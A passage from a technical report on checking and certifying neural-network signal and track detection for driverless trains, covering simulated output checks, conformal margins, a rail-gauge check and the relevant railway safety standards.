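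Researchers tried two checks on the network's output. The first uses a map of the yard. It discards signals detected where the map has none, and stops the train if the network detects no signal where the map has one. The second checks the shape of the detected sign. The stop sign and two signs that permit movement all contain a pair of similar shapes, which are level for "stop" and at 45 or 90 degrees for the others. A short conventional program finds the outlines and measures their angle. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* reports an earlier test on generated images, in which this second check reduced one network's false detections from 3,545 to 3 but also reduced its correct detections from 26,790 to 22,831.

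Each row of the table shows the results of 500 simulated runs, with the average distance in the model's own units.

| Checks on the network's output | Runs without a dangerous situation | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Shape of the sign | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Known signal positions | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Both | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The 100% figure has no practical value because the train soon stopped at a signal that did not exist. Checking known positions fixed this and let the train move through the yard, but 86 of the 500 runs still became dangerous.

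Adding the shape check made the result worse, and Gruteser and colleagues found out why. A signal may show "go" when the network first detects it and then change back to "stop". Because the position check has already found a signal where it expected one, it no longer stops the train. If the shape program then wrongly rejects the network's correct detection of "stop", the train passes the signal. The check would also need the signal's current state to prevent this, but a train that received the state by radio would no longer need a camera to read the signal.

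The 82.8% applies to this network in this yard, and a better network would improve on it. The simulation also picks each photograph at random, so it leaves out errors that persist from one picture to the next. The simulation is mainly useful for finding harmful combinations like the one above before a real train encounters them.

### Margins around detected signals

Some safety arguments allow for inaccurate outputs by adding a margin. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) does this for French railway signals, using the same method that set the walking robot's margins around chairs. Its dataset contains 3,414 images from videos of 41 train journeys, with 3,508 signals marked by hand.

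For each signal in a set of calibration images, they calculate how far the network's rectangle would have to grow to contain the whole signal. If there are $n$ of these values and the margin may fail for a share $\alpha$ of signals, they use the value at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

in order of size, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 signals and an allowed failure share of 1%, this is the 990th smallest value. The method works with any network as a black box, and on average over many repetitions, a new signal lies inside its enlarged rectangle at least 99% of the time.

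The signals must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping a calibration signal with a future one would not change any probabilities. Andéol and colleagues left at least five seconds between selected frames to avoid repeating the same signal. But images from one journey share much of their light and weather, so the number of independent tests is closer to 41 than to 3,414.

The guarantee for individual rectangles applies only to signals that the network has detected, since a missed signal has no rectangle to enlarge. The collection may also contain too few difficult signals. Andéol and colleagues selected the frames with another detector, set to respond even to weak evidence, and then marked every visible signal in them. A signal that this detector missed is in the collection only if the detector responded to something else in the same frame. Checks at surveyed signals do not have this weakness,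 and an engineer could use the same readings to count misses and to calculate the margin for the signals that the network found.

### Checking the rails themselves

The distance between the rails is another known quantity, 1,435 mm on most European lines. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025), a presentation hosted by the safety-software company CLEARSY, describes a prototype that uses this distance to check whether the track ahead is free. A neural network looks for the track in a camera image and proposes a path. A separate conventional program then looks for a rail on each side of this path in another camera's image. It calculates whether the two lines could be parallel rails 1,435 mm apart, with permitted bends and slopes. If they could, it outputs the distance to the end of the visible rails. Otherwise it outputs zero, and the train has to stop.

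The idea is that checking a proposed path is much easier than finding one. Engineers can verify the checking program with established methods, and the safety argument does not depend on the network. The network, trained on only 650 images from a train simulation game, was about 90% accurate. If it proposes a wrong path, the train should be delayed but remain safe. This check works at every point along the line without a record of the train's position, unlike a check at a surveyed sign.

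Henon's argument assumes that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. This is doubtful, because an obstacle need not hide a rail. A railway carriage is about 3 m wide and extends some 0.7 m beyond the rails on each side, so it could hit a person standing beside the track without the person ever hiding a rail. Even a person between the rails may leave both visible. From a camera 3 m above the middle of the track, a centred person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide hides a strip of ground that widens to at most

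$$0.5 \times \frac{3}{3-1.7} \approx 1.15 \text{ m},$$

which is narrower than the track. The rail check would be good at detecting a lorry across both rails, but the system would need another way to detect people. Henon presents it as a proof of concept, and a real system would combine more types of sensor.

### What railways could certify in 2026

European railway standards offer no complete route to approval for any of these designs. EN 50128, for software, and EN 50129, for safety cases, do not cover components whose behaviour depends on training data. Gleirscher and colleagues add that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a safety argument only against random hardware faults, so a safety case under that standard cannot use the product of six miss probabilities. IEC 61508, the general standard on which many others build, classes artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for safety integrity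 levels 2 to 4. Braband and Schäbe note that this entry concerns programs that correct faults in a running system. They think a learned component could still be acceptable if its behaviour is statistically predictable.

The Bremen researchers therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case and can account for errors from machine learning. They would certify the conventional parts of the train under the railway standards and use UL 4600 only for perception. On this basis, Peleska and colleagues consider driverless freight and metro trains on open lines certifiable, but not high-speed passenger trains, because existing obstacle detection is reliable only up to about 120 km/h. Braband and Schäbe, commenting on a 2019 draft, observed that UL 4600 lists what a developer has to argue but not how. A developer could therefore use an argument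 based on independent channels only if they could support the claim of independence.

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom wrote in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) that railways so far use AI only in functions that are not critical to safety, such as predictive maintenance of points and track circuits. They say railways do not use it to detect obstacles on the rails, for example, and note that models with 80 to 99% accuracy fall far short of the required failure rates.

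Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list several newer documents that could help. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions until a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is ready. DIN DKE SPEC 99004, from 2025, covers how to define and maintain the operational design domain of a railway AI system. The European Union's AI Act classes many railway applications as high-risk and requires transparency, traceability and human oversight for them. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude that these documents still give no clear guidelines for safety-critical AI on railways. This is one manufacturer's assessment, not a regulator's decision, but the Dutch trial is consistent with it, since the train had a safety driver on board and ran under the existing Dutch train protection system.

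A railway can already collect known-output checks by running the perception system in the background while a driver or a conventional protection system remains responsible for safety. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year and reading 50 signs an hour, would collect 25 million readings a year. If those readings were independent and error-free, the upper limit on the error rate for signs would be about one in 8 million readings, or $6 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is within level 1. Reaching level 3 for signs would take the same fleet about 60 years, and none of the sign readings would count towards the 2.5 million obstacles.
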